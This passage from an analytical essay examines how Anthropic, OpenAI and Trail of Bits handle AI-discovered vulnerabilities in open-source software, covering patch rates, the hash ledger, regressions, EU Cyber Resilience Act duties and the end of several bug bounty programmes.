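Human checking is a bigger problem. Haynes assumes that checking a patch takes half an hour. At that rate, checking one patch for each of Anthropic's 5,087 reports would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's full-time work for one person. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic already describes itself as "bottlenecked" on people to validate findings. If the same people had to approve every patch before a report went out, the warnings would come later.

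That queue already delays warnings, even though no patch is required. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that came through that review. Some of the remaining findings were duplicates of known bugs, and Anthropic says limited capacity has kept it from reporting many real ones.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identifies 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier analysis, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), mentions an OpenSSL flaw that the company AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace up to then. The gap between candidates and reports has since widened from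 about 21,400 to about 32,900, though many candidates may be duplicates or false alarms.

To get around the queue, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October 2026. This free service, which Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes as an "optional fast track", sends findings to enrolled projects without waiting for human review. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the findings include a fix when one is available, and that maintainers can say what kind of proposed patches they would find useful. Security testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 good enough for Anthropic's normal disclosure process, 11 genuine but already known or duplicated, and one invalid.

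Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that a report with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify it immediately. Quick proof may therefore be more useful than a patch to a well-staffed project. Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified reports, so it won't help the maintainers who most need someone else to write the fix.

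An agent can attempt a patch without delaying the warning by sending the report first and the patch later. Anthropic's policy allows this, since no report has to wait for a patch and the company offers to keep working on a fix with the maintainer. But the maintainer then starts triage without the patch, which is when Mozilla found it useful, and may have begun a different fix by the time it arrives. Sending both together seems better if the agent can finish the patch in an hour, but a longer attempt shouldn't hold up the report.

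Shorter deadlines also make an early patch more valuable, because Anthropic will normally publish after 30 days even if nobody has repaired the flaw. In May it put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks, which suggests that 30 days is usually enough, although the average could only include bugs already patched at that early stage of the programme and so left out the slowest repairs. Anthropic also has serious reports that are past the earlier 90-day deadline, and on 16 November it said it was giving those maintainers 30 more days before it publishes. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that these flaws had already remained unpatched for more than three times the new deadline.

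Anthropic accepts that shortening maintainers' deadlines may put more pressure on them. To reduce the burden, it says it will keep including a patch or a mitigation "where possible", but it has not made this commitment any firmer.

### What the hash ledger proves

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unfixed flaw, so outsiders would normally have to trust its account of what it found and when. Its ledger is meant to reduce the need for trust, and it works like this:

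1. Anthropic writes up a finding in a fixed format. The document names the project and the place in the code, and contains the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a fingerprint of the proof of concept.
2. It computes the document's hash with SHA-3-512, a public formula. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash.
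3. It publishes the hash. Until Anthropic has told the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a date.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the document. Anyone can run the same formula on it and compare the result with the hash in the ledger.

If the document's hash matches the one Anthropic published, Anthropic hasn't altered the document since publishing that hash, but the match doesn't show that the flaw is real. The dates are less certain, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof of the timing needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

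The document has no field for a candidate patch, which is the most important limit for a patch requirement. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, and an outsider could verify every revealed entry without learning whether Anthropic had written a fix when it sent the report.

Critics have mostly complained about how little the programme reveals. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches and called the company's "trust us" approach a big problem. Some secrecy was unavoidable in June, when many of the reports had not yet reached the 90-day deadline. But Garrity found that month that ten findings were still hidden after the deadline, and the need to protect users doesn't obviously explain why. Anthropic may have granted extensions, which the policy allows.

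By September the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. The wait between a patch and full disclosure may explain part of the gap, but Garrity also found that the ledger did not match Anthropic's separate lists of advisories, and that the company had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data, but anyone could repeat these counts from the public pages.

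Garrity's doubts about the true-positive rate are less persuasive. They rest partly on the ledger having more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new hash, so a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false alarm. Garrity has better evidence on severity. Among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. That difference will matter more from January, when a serious rating will mean a deadline of 30 days instead of 45. Anthropic says it generally defers to the maintainer's rating, which should prevent many disputes.

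In November, Anthropic lowered three totals on its dashboard after finding that many reports duplicated its other findings, and it publicly explained the change. The correction makes the dashboard more credible, but the duplicates mean that maintainers had received many reports of bugs Anthropic had already told them about.

The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) noted in June that Anthropic had revealed only 27 of 1,611 ledger entries. It called for AI companies to publish combined, anonymous data sooner, including data on their dealings with maintainers. Such data could include how many reports carried a patch and how many of those patches maintainers merged, and publishing these counts wouldn't expose any unfixed flaws.

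## OpenAI's Patch the Planet, where engineers develop fixes with maintainers

Since June 2026, OpenAI has funded engineers who write fixes with open-source maintainers, though it doesn't promise to send patches with the flaws it reports. It runs the programme, Patch the Planet, with Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in DARPA's contest. Trail of Bits publishes how many of the reported issues have a patch and how many of those patches maintainers have accepted. Anthropic publishes how many of its reported flaws now have a fix, but not how many of its reports came with a patch or how many of those patches maintainers used. Patch the Planet's figures therefore give a better view of how far repair keeps up with discovery when somebody pays for the repairs.

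### What OpenAI promises when it reports a flaw

OpenAI announced its policy for flaws in other people's software in June 2025, and the newest version, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), dates from 22 September. A report typically contains a summary of the impact, the affected versions, and steps to reproduce the flaw or a proof of concept. Where feasible, OpenAI adds something to make reproduction easier, such as a ready-made test environment. The policy doesn't list a patch, so on paper OpenAI offers less than Anthropic, which sends a candidate patch if it has one.

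OpenAI says it will generally follow the recipient's reporting procedure. A project that asks for a proposed fix, as the Linux kernel does, could therefore expect one, although OpenAI reserves the right to report in another way. A security engineer reviews every report before it goes out, including reports of flaws that an automated system found.

The policy sets no publication date. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but may publish without it if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainer doesn't respond, or the maintainer hasn't acted diligently. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expected its models to find more complex bugs, which could take longer to fix properly. Anthropic has since responded to better models in nearly the opposite way, by cutting its deadline for serious flaws to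 30 days.

An open-ended timetable spares volunteers the deadline pressure that FFmpeg's supporters complained about, but it also removes a reason to finish the repair. OpenAI can still publish if it thinks a maintainer is too slow, but the maintainer can't know when it will do so.

### Codex Security writes patches for findings that people accept

OpenAI already had a tool that could write patches. Its agent Aardvark entered a private beta in October 2025, and Codex Security later replaced it, according to the website Anti-Abuse. Codex Security works out how someone might attack a program, looks for plausible flaws, checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, and proposes a patch.

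OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* describes a workflow in which repair begins after the user has accepted a finding. Codex then confirms the problem, writes a small patch, adds regression tests and checks that legitimate behaviour still works. A patch requirement would reverse this order by making the agent write the patch before the maintainer had decided whether the behaviour needed fixing. Accepting the finding first would avoid useless patches for projects like Apache POI, which don't treat every crash as a security problem.

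The tool also finds flaws quickly. In 30 days of beta testing, it reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. By June 2026 it had scanned more than 30 million code changes. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* reports that human reviewers had confirmed more than 70,000 fixes and that another 500,000 findings had been "resolved automatically".

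That last phrase may overstate the result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* describes the 500,000 as findings "automatically determined to be fixed", meaning that software judged the flaws to be gone, regardless of who changed the code. PatchBench showed how often automatic checks can accept a bad patch, so the 70,000 fixes that people confirmed are better evidence. But we can't calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many patches reviewers rejected.

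### What the engineers do before a maintainer sees a patch

According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers begin each project by asking the maintainers what help they want, such as checking reports, writing patches or improving the project's automatic tests. The engineers then use OpenAI's models to search the code. Before submitting a security issue, they reproduce it, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess its severity. They write and submit patches in the way the project prefers, and the maintainers decide which ones to use and how to handle disclosure.

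Removing duplicates is the easiest part to automate, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Even simple AI tools do it well when they can compare the affected lines of code. Judging severity is harder, because models rate everything as critical unless given guidance. The best guidance came from the projects themselves. For example, the security documentation of PyCA, a group that maintains cryptographic software for Python, greatly reduced false alarms.

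A good agent can do some of this filtering. While testing zlib, a widely used compression library, GPT-5.5-Cyber found a real crash that could happen only if another program used the library in an extremely unlikely way. It recorded the crash as unreachable and moved on to more serious problems. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) attributes this to strict rules about what counted as reportable and a model able to apply them. It warns that an agent without such rules will confidently produce "mountains of noise".

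Maintainers don't always want the engineers to write the patch. Trail of Bits privately reported eight issues in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. SecurityWeek describes the researchers as developing patches before anything reaches maintainers, but for aiohttp the report alone was enough, and waiting for a patch would only have delayed the fixes.

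### How many issues have a patch

The first sprint covered 19 projects and found hundreds of issues. Trail of Bits publicly filed 51 of these issues and submitted 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Maintainers had merged 37 of them by the 22 June announcement. Some of the 64 had little to do with fixing vulnerabilities. One clarified a confirmation message on PyPI, the main site for distributing Python packages, and others added features. The public count also left out most of the work handled through private channels.

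By the autumn, the programme covered 72 codebases. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives these totals:

| Status | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written but not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |
| All reported issues | 2,055 | 100% |

So even in a programme focused on repair, two-thirds of the reported issues had no patch. Requiring a patch before each report would have held back those 1,376 issues. Some maintainers may have preferred to write the fix themselves, as aiohttp's did, but the total suggests that the engineers can't write patches as fast as they find problems.

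Maintainers had accepted patches for 23% of the issues in Patch the Planet, compared with 12.4% of Anthropic's reports. This is mildly encouraging for funded repair, but the two groups are quite different. The Patch the Planet projects agreed to take part, and their issues seem to include many ordinary bugs.

The table lists every written patch as either open or accepted, so either maintainers have rejected none or Trail of Bits removes the rejected ones from the count. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* reports that the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, did replace a Trail of Bits patch with their own, and that their version contained a crash that a user could trigger from outside. So maintainers' control over patches doesn't guarantee a better result, though freenginx's maintainers may have had good reasons for wanting a different design.

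The maintainers' comments that Trail of Bits has published are very positive. One wrote that the findings were all correct and came with patches that "only needed minor tweaks on our side". Another had received hundreds of reports, many with proposed fixes. These testimonials are on a page that invites other projects to apply, so we shouldn't expect them to include complaints.

Curl's maintainer gave a more mixed account in *Daniel's week June 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg wrote that a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. Curl confirmed one as a vulnerability. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives, despite human checking. Fixing ordinary bugs is useful, but counting all 22 issues as security fixes would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

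Stenberg also gives an example of why someone should check an AI's proposed fix. In another batch of 45 AI findings, the curl project confirmed five as vulnerabilities. One finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have replaced correct code with a version Stenberg considered inferior. A maintainer who knew the code less well might have accepted the change.

### Regressions after two rounds of human review

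In October 2026, Trail of Bits reported on whether its own patches had broken anything. The report covered every patch that its engineers had written and maintainers had merged, more than 130 pull requests in total. For each one, an agent looked for possible regressions and ran a test before and after the change to confirm them. Engineers reviewed the results and confirmed 21 regressions. Sixteen broke a feature, four affected building or testing the software, and one made the software slower. None broke a security protection.

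That is about 16 regressions per 100 merged pull requests, even though security engineers wrote the patches with AI help and maintainers accepted them. The rate is about three times the 5% that Li and Paxson found for developers' security fixes, though Trail of Bits searched much harder for mistakes. It is close to the bottom of Yin and colleagues' range for operating system fixes, but they also counted fixes that didn't work.

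The true number could be higher. A single run of the agent produced 58 possible regressions, 21 of which were real, and further runs produced new candidates that engineers would have had to check. Trail of Bits also doesn't count incomplete fixes as regressions, so the review doesn't show how many patches left part of the flaw in place.

The 130 pull requests are also far fewer than the 472 accepted patches. One pull request can fix several issues, and maintainers may have written many of the accepted patches themselves. If they did, the programme's total partly measures how well maintainers respond to good reports.

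The review followed a dispute over 1Password's study, which found that few patches written by AI without human supervision were clean fixes. Trail of Bits replied in September that the benchmark misrepresented AI patching. Results from Patch the Planet can't settle that dispute, because its engineers could improve or discard a bad draft before anyone outside saw it. If agents had to attempt patches without such engineers to check them, maintainers would receive the bad drafts too.

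### Could funded repair reach most projects?

The opening sprint required a lot of skilled labour. Trail of Bits assigned 25 engineers, about a fifth of its workforce, for five days, according to Wired's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. That is 125 working days for 37 merged pull requests, or about 3.4 days each. The engineers also spent that time finding flaws, building test tools and handling private reports, so a repair alone should take less time.

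The best published figures on time per fix come from a related project, in which Trail of Bits backports Linux fixes, adapting them to the older, stable versions that many people run. A fix in the newest version doesn't protect those users until someone backports it. Trail of Bits uses Codex to find missing fixes, adapt them and run tests, and an engineer then reviews and submits each one. A simple backport takes about 30 minutes of human attention and a harder one about three hours. By 29 October, the project had helped deliver fixes for 149 known flaws to stable kernel releases.

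At those rates, the 1,376 issues without a patch would take one engineer between 688 and 4,128 hours, or 17 to 103 working weeks. That seems manageable for a large AI company, though the estimate is probably too low, because a backport starts from a fix that already exists, and some of the 149 needed no changes. The times also exclude regression testing and the maintainer's own review.

Money for engineers wouldn't remove that last step. One participant said it would take a while to get through all the findings, and 207 patches were waiting for acceptance in the autumn. New flaws also keep arriving. In the week after its sprint, curl had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for announcement, five more than a week earlier. In October it was preparing a release to fix 22 more, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Although a week of expert help is welcome, a project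 like curl needs help all year.

The program is also limited to projects that apply and that Trail of Bits chooses. Each gets one engineer for a week and six months of ChatGPT Pro. The program's 72 codebases are far fewer than the 680 projects that have received reports from Anthropic. If a library's only maintainer has stopped answering email, no one can apply or take part in the opening conversation, although the library may need repairs more than Python or Go does. OpenAI funds this work voluntarily and could stop.

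The main advantage of a patch requirement over a voluntary programme is that it could in principle reach finders who would never pay for repairs. But Patch the Planet's results depend on people who can reject a false alarm, rewrite a poor patch and ask a maintainer what the software is supposed to do. Most finders don't have a security firm to check their patches. The programme's success therefore supports paying skilled people to repair software more than it supports making every agent send a patch.

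Trail of Bits has tried to pass on some of that skill by publishing two tools for coding agents. One writes patches, applies the two-sided test and tries to restore the underlying rule that the flaw broke. The other looks for regressions. It produced 25% fewer false alarms than an ordinary Codex agent but failed to gather enough evidence to confirm some regressions that Trail of Bits already knew about. The company is still building an evaluation of the patch-writing tool, so it isn't yet clear how well the method works without the company's engineers.

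## Enforcement through EU law and bug bounty rules

Anthropic and OpenAI set their own terms for reporting flaws and can change them at any time. From 11 December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require companies that sell software or connected devices in Europe to report flaws they find in other people's components and to hand over any fix they have written. This is probably the closest any law comes to requiring a patch, but it doesn't make anyone attempt one before reporting, and it doesn't cover a company that only searches software it never ships.

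### What a manufacturer must report, repair and share

The rule is in Article 13(6). A component is a piece of software or hardware that a manufacturer builds into its own product, and open-source libraries count even if nobody sells them. A manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component has to do the following:

1. Report it to whoever makes or maintains the component.
2. Address and remediate it under the Act's general rules for handling vulnerabilities.
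3. If it has developed a modification that addresses the vulnerability, share the relevant code or documentation with the same person.

Article 13(6) requires a manufacturer to report a flaw when it identifies one, and to share a fix once one exists. A strict patch requirement would reverse that order by putting work on a fix before the report. The article sets no number of days for either step.

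Suppose a company sells security cameras that use an open-source image library, and its agent finds a memory error in the library's code. The company must report the flaw to the library's maintainer and deal with it in the cameras, even if it can't write a patch for the library and has to protect the cameras some other way. If it does write a patch, it must send that to the maintainer too.

Article 13(6) doesn't apply to an AI laboratory that runs the same agent over the same library but doesn't ship the library in any product, so that rule wouldn't stop the laboratory from keeping both the flaw and a finished patch to itself. Sending the patch wouldn't bring the laboratory under the Act, because the Act exempts people who contribute code to open-source projects they aren't responsible for. Without that exemption, offering a fix would be legally riskier than staying silent.

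Google, for example, uses Big Sleep to search FFmpeg for flaws and also ships FFmpeg in Chrome. If Chrome counts as a product under the Act, which seems likely, Google will have to report the flaws it finds in Chrome's copy of FFmpeg and share any patches it writes for them. But under draft guidance from the European Commission, manufacturers only have to report flaws in the version of a component that they integrate. So if Chrome's copy leaves out the decoder for Rebel Assault II, the law probably wouldn't have covered the flaw that started the dispute.

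An AI company's main product may also fall outside the Act. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the final guidance by the law firm Orrick, says the Act usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely. A chatbot used only in a web browser would therefore normally be exempt, while an app that people install could be covered. A company that offers both might have duties for the libraries inside its app but none for the hundreds of other projects its agents search.

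### What the Commission's guidance adds

The Commission published draft guidance in March 2026 and adopted the final version on 27 July. The guidance isn't binding, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects it to influence how national authorities enforce the law.

Under the draft, a manufacturer should share a fix in a form that the maintainer can easily check, such as a proposed change to the project's code, and under a compatible licence, and should generally follow any guidelines the project has for security fixes. The manufacturer doesn't have to get the fix accepted, and the maintainer may solve the problem differently. The manufacturer doesn't have to use the maintainer's fix either. If the maintainer has already repaired the image library and the camera company would rather change a setting elsewhere in its cameras, the company needn't share that change.

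Following a project's guidelines could be difficult if the project refuses AI-generated code. The Act lets manufacturers share "code or documentation", so a written explanation of the cause and the repair might be enough. No authority has yet had to decide whether it is.

The final guidance has more detail on reporting. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's summary, explains that manufacturers should use a project's own reporting channels, and that they don't have to report a flaw if they can confirm the maintainer already knows about it. A popular library may be in hundreds of products whose makers all run similar agents, and without this exemption each maker would have to send the maintainer the same report. The exemption may not prevent many duplicates, though. While a flaw is under embargo, a company can often find out whether the maintainer knows about it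 only by asking, which gives the maintainer another message to answer.

Manufacturers also don't have to report a flaw in a component that no longer has a maintainer, which is understandable because there is nobody to tell. But the camera company could then repair its own copy of an abandoned library while other users never learn about the flaw.

Article 13(6) sets no tests that a shared fix must pass. The manufacturer has a reason to test it anyway, because a bad patch would break its own product. An outside finder who never runs the software has much less reason to. But a patch that works in one product can still be wrong for the library. If the cameras only open small pictures, a patch that refuses all large ones would work in them but cause a regression for nearly everyone else. The maintainer therefore has to review a manufacturer's patch as carefully as any other.

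### Fines and exemptions

A manufacturer that breaks Article 13 can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2.5% limit applies once turnover passes €600 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million. When setting the fine, authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how big the company is.

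The rule will take effect gradually. Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from Article 13 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date, and an ordinary security update usually doesn't count as a substantial modification. For products the Act covers, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

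The Act generally doesn't cover people who give away open-source software without making money from it. Foundations that support open-source projects have some lighter duties, but authorities can't fine them. The Act therefore puts most of the work on companies that profit from a component, as FFmpeg's developers wanted.

The duty to share should also be easier to enforce than a duty to attempt a patch. Manufacturers must document the vulnerabilities they learn about and show authorities their records on request. If a company has fixed its own copy of a library, the fix is in the product it sells, so an authority could compare that copy with the maintainer's version and ask why the company never sent the fix. Outsiders have no similar way to check that a finder seriously tried to write a patch and failed.

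One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, when they learn that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, whether or not a patch exists. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available.

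Security experts opposed an earlier version of this duty, which required software publishers to tell ENISA about flaws that had no patch yet. ITPro's *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"* describes an open letter in which senior figures from more than 50 organisations called the draft rules "counterproductive" and warned that they would create new threats. Sharing unpatched flaws with more people increases the chance of a leak, but lawmakers kept the duty to warn before a fix is ready. Both here and in Article 13(6), EU law treats an early warning as more urgent than a finished patch.

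### Why bug bounties stopped paying

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for finding flaws, so they could enforce a patch requirement by refusing to pay for a report without a good patch. In 2026, several of the best-known programmes instead stopped paying or restricted who could report.

Curl's programme ended first, at the end of January, because of the worthless reports it received. Stenberg told the Swedish site etn.se that the project had to slow the flow of reports "in order not to drown" (*cURL removes bug bounties*). Joshua Rogers, a well-known bug hunter who uses AI, supported the decision, although it removed a possible source of income for people like him.

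Curl also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to GitHub. A few weeks later, Stenberg (2026) admitted in *curl security moves again* that the move was a mistake. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying bounties.

By then the reports were changing. Stenberg dates the start of curl's "high quality chaos" to around March 2026. Ending the payments may have driven away people who sent junk hoping for quick money, but AI models were also improving, so it is hard to say how much the decision helped. It didn't stop people from sending good reports.

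The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne ran from 2013 with pooled donations, paid for flaws found in open-source projects that many companies rely on. HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to the programme on 27 March, saying that AI had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them (HackerOne, 2026). It was worried about having more findings than maintainers could fix, whereas curl mainly wanted to get rid of worthless reports.

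Its decision affected projects that had no say in it. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, had offered rewards through the programme since 2016. Node.js explains in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it depends on volunteers and has no budget of its own for rewards. It still accepts reports but can't pay for them.

In October, Google paused the part of its open-source bounty that covered vulnerabilities in its products (Rudra, 2026, *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*). Google has far more engineers than curl or Node.js, so money for staff doesn't seem to be enough to keep a bounty open.

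### Paying for a repair or for a patch

The Internet Bug Bounty came close to rewarding repair, because it paid only after the project had fixed the flaw and published an advisory. The finder received 80% of the reward and the project's maintainers received 20%.

Finders had some reason to help with repairs, because an unrepaired flaw earned them nothing. But their share was the same whether they wrote the patch or waited for a volunteer to write it. Maintainers had to triage the report, repair the flaw and publish the advisory before anyone got paid. Even as AI made flaws easier to find, the programme still offered four times as much for finding a flaw as for fixing it. In DARPA's contest, by contrast, a patch was worth three times as much as proof of a flaw.

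The old rules had an advantage over paying for patches directly, because HackerOne waited for the maintainers to settle on a fix and didn't have to judge whether a patch was good. A program that paid on receipt of a patch would need its own reviewers, or it would end up paying for patches that stop the crash without fixing the vulnerability.

GitHub still pays for flaws in its own products. In July 2026, it introduced fixed rates for its public programme, from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one (GitHub, 2026). The rates include no separate payment for a patch, though GitHub can add a bonus for exceptional work. Requiring patches would make little sense for this programme, because outsiders can't see much of GitHub's code.

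Neither GitHub's rates nor the Internet Bug Bounty's rules set a payment for patches, and neither programme required them. Akrites does require a patch, but it isn't a bounty programme.

### An ignored report, no payment or a fine

| Sanction | Who can apply it | Who would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the report | The project's maintainers | Finders who want the flaw fixed or want credit for it |
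| Withholding payment | Whoever runs or funds the bounty | Finders who want the money |
| A fine | National authorities or courts in the EU | Manufacturers, from December 2027 |

Any project can ignore a report without effort or anyone else's approval, and the Linux kernel's developers warn that they may do so. But if the flaw is real, ignoring the report hurts the project's users more than the finder.

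Withholding payment is safer, because the maintainer can still read the report and repair the flaw. But it only works on people who want to be paid. A laboratory that spends tens of thousands of dollars on a search is unlikely to change its methods for one of GitHub's rewards. Since the bounty closures of 2026, curl and Node.js have had no payment to withhold.

GitHub has also adopted a milder measure, limiting the number of reports it takes from researchers who haven't yet built a good enough record on HackerOne. This reduces the volume but still lets a newcomer report a serious flaw. It would do less to limit reports from an AI company that already has an excellent record and thousands of genuine findings.

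Only the fine is large enough to worry a big company. But it applies when a manufacturer fails to report, repair or share, and a manufacturer that does all three has no duty to attempt a patch for the component itself. A laboratory that searches for vulnerabilities in software it doesn't ship faces no fine under Article 13(6).

### Should the law oblige AI developers to supply fixes?

No government appears to have published a proposal in 2026 requiring AI developers to supply fixes for flaws their models find in other people's software. The Commission's guidance covers manufacturers' duties, and the 2026 guidance from CISA and its foreign partners covers how to run a disclosure programme. The arguments for and against such a law therefore have to come from disputes over voluntary rules.

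The best argument for a legal duty is that voluntary promises are weak, since outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps its promise about patches, and OpenAI doesn't make one. A duty to share fixes that already exist, like the one in Article 13(6), would burden these companies very little and would answer critics who suspect them of holding fixes back.

A duty to produce a fix is much harder to defend. Judging by PatchBench, even a willing developer would often have no good patch to send, and the threat of a penalty would encourage it to send a bad one. Placing the duty on developers is also a problem because, when a customer uses a model to search for flaws, the customer learns about the flaw and decides whether to report it. The developer may never know the flaw exists unless it closely monitors its customers' security work, which many of them would dislike. It couldn't monitor customers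 who run an open model on their own computers.

### Could a strict rule silence finders?

A finder who can't get a report read without a patch may not report the flaw at all. The flaw then stays in the software until somebody else, possibly an attacker, finds it. Another finder might publish the details without warning the maintainer, which takes less work than writing a patch and still earns public credit. Attackers would then learn about the flaw at the same time as the maintainer.

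The Internet Bug Bounty used to discourage finders from publishing flaws without warning, because it paid only for flaws they had first reported to the project under its security policy. When the programme paused, Node.js lost its funding for bounties and this deterrent, but it has asked researchers to keep reporting flaws.

Curl's experience is fairly reassuring, because good reports kept arriving after the project stopped paying for them. But requiring a patch adds unpaid work, which is different from removing a reward. A company with an agent could probably produce some kind of patch for every report, while a hobbyist who found a single flaw might give up. Nobody has published figures on how many finders a patch requirement has put off, and they would be hard to collect because a project can't count reports it never receives.

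Legal duties can discourage people from looking for flaws. The EU's duty to notify authorities depends on what a manufacturer knows, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that companies don't have to search all their old products for problems. Article 13(6) also applies only once a manufacturer identifies a flaw. A company might therefore try to keep its compliance costs down by not running an agent on its components. The Act limits this by requiring manufacturers to check the components they integrate and to test their products regularly throughout the support period. Outside laboratories and hobbyists have no such obligation, so they could stop searching if a duty made finding flaws too burdensome.
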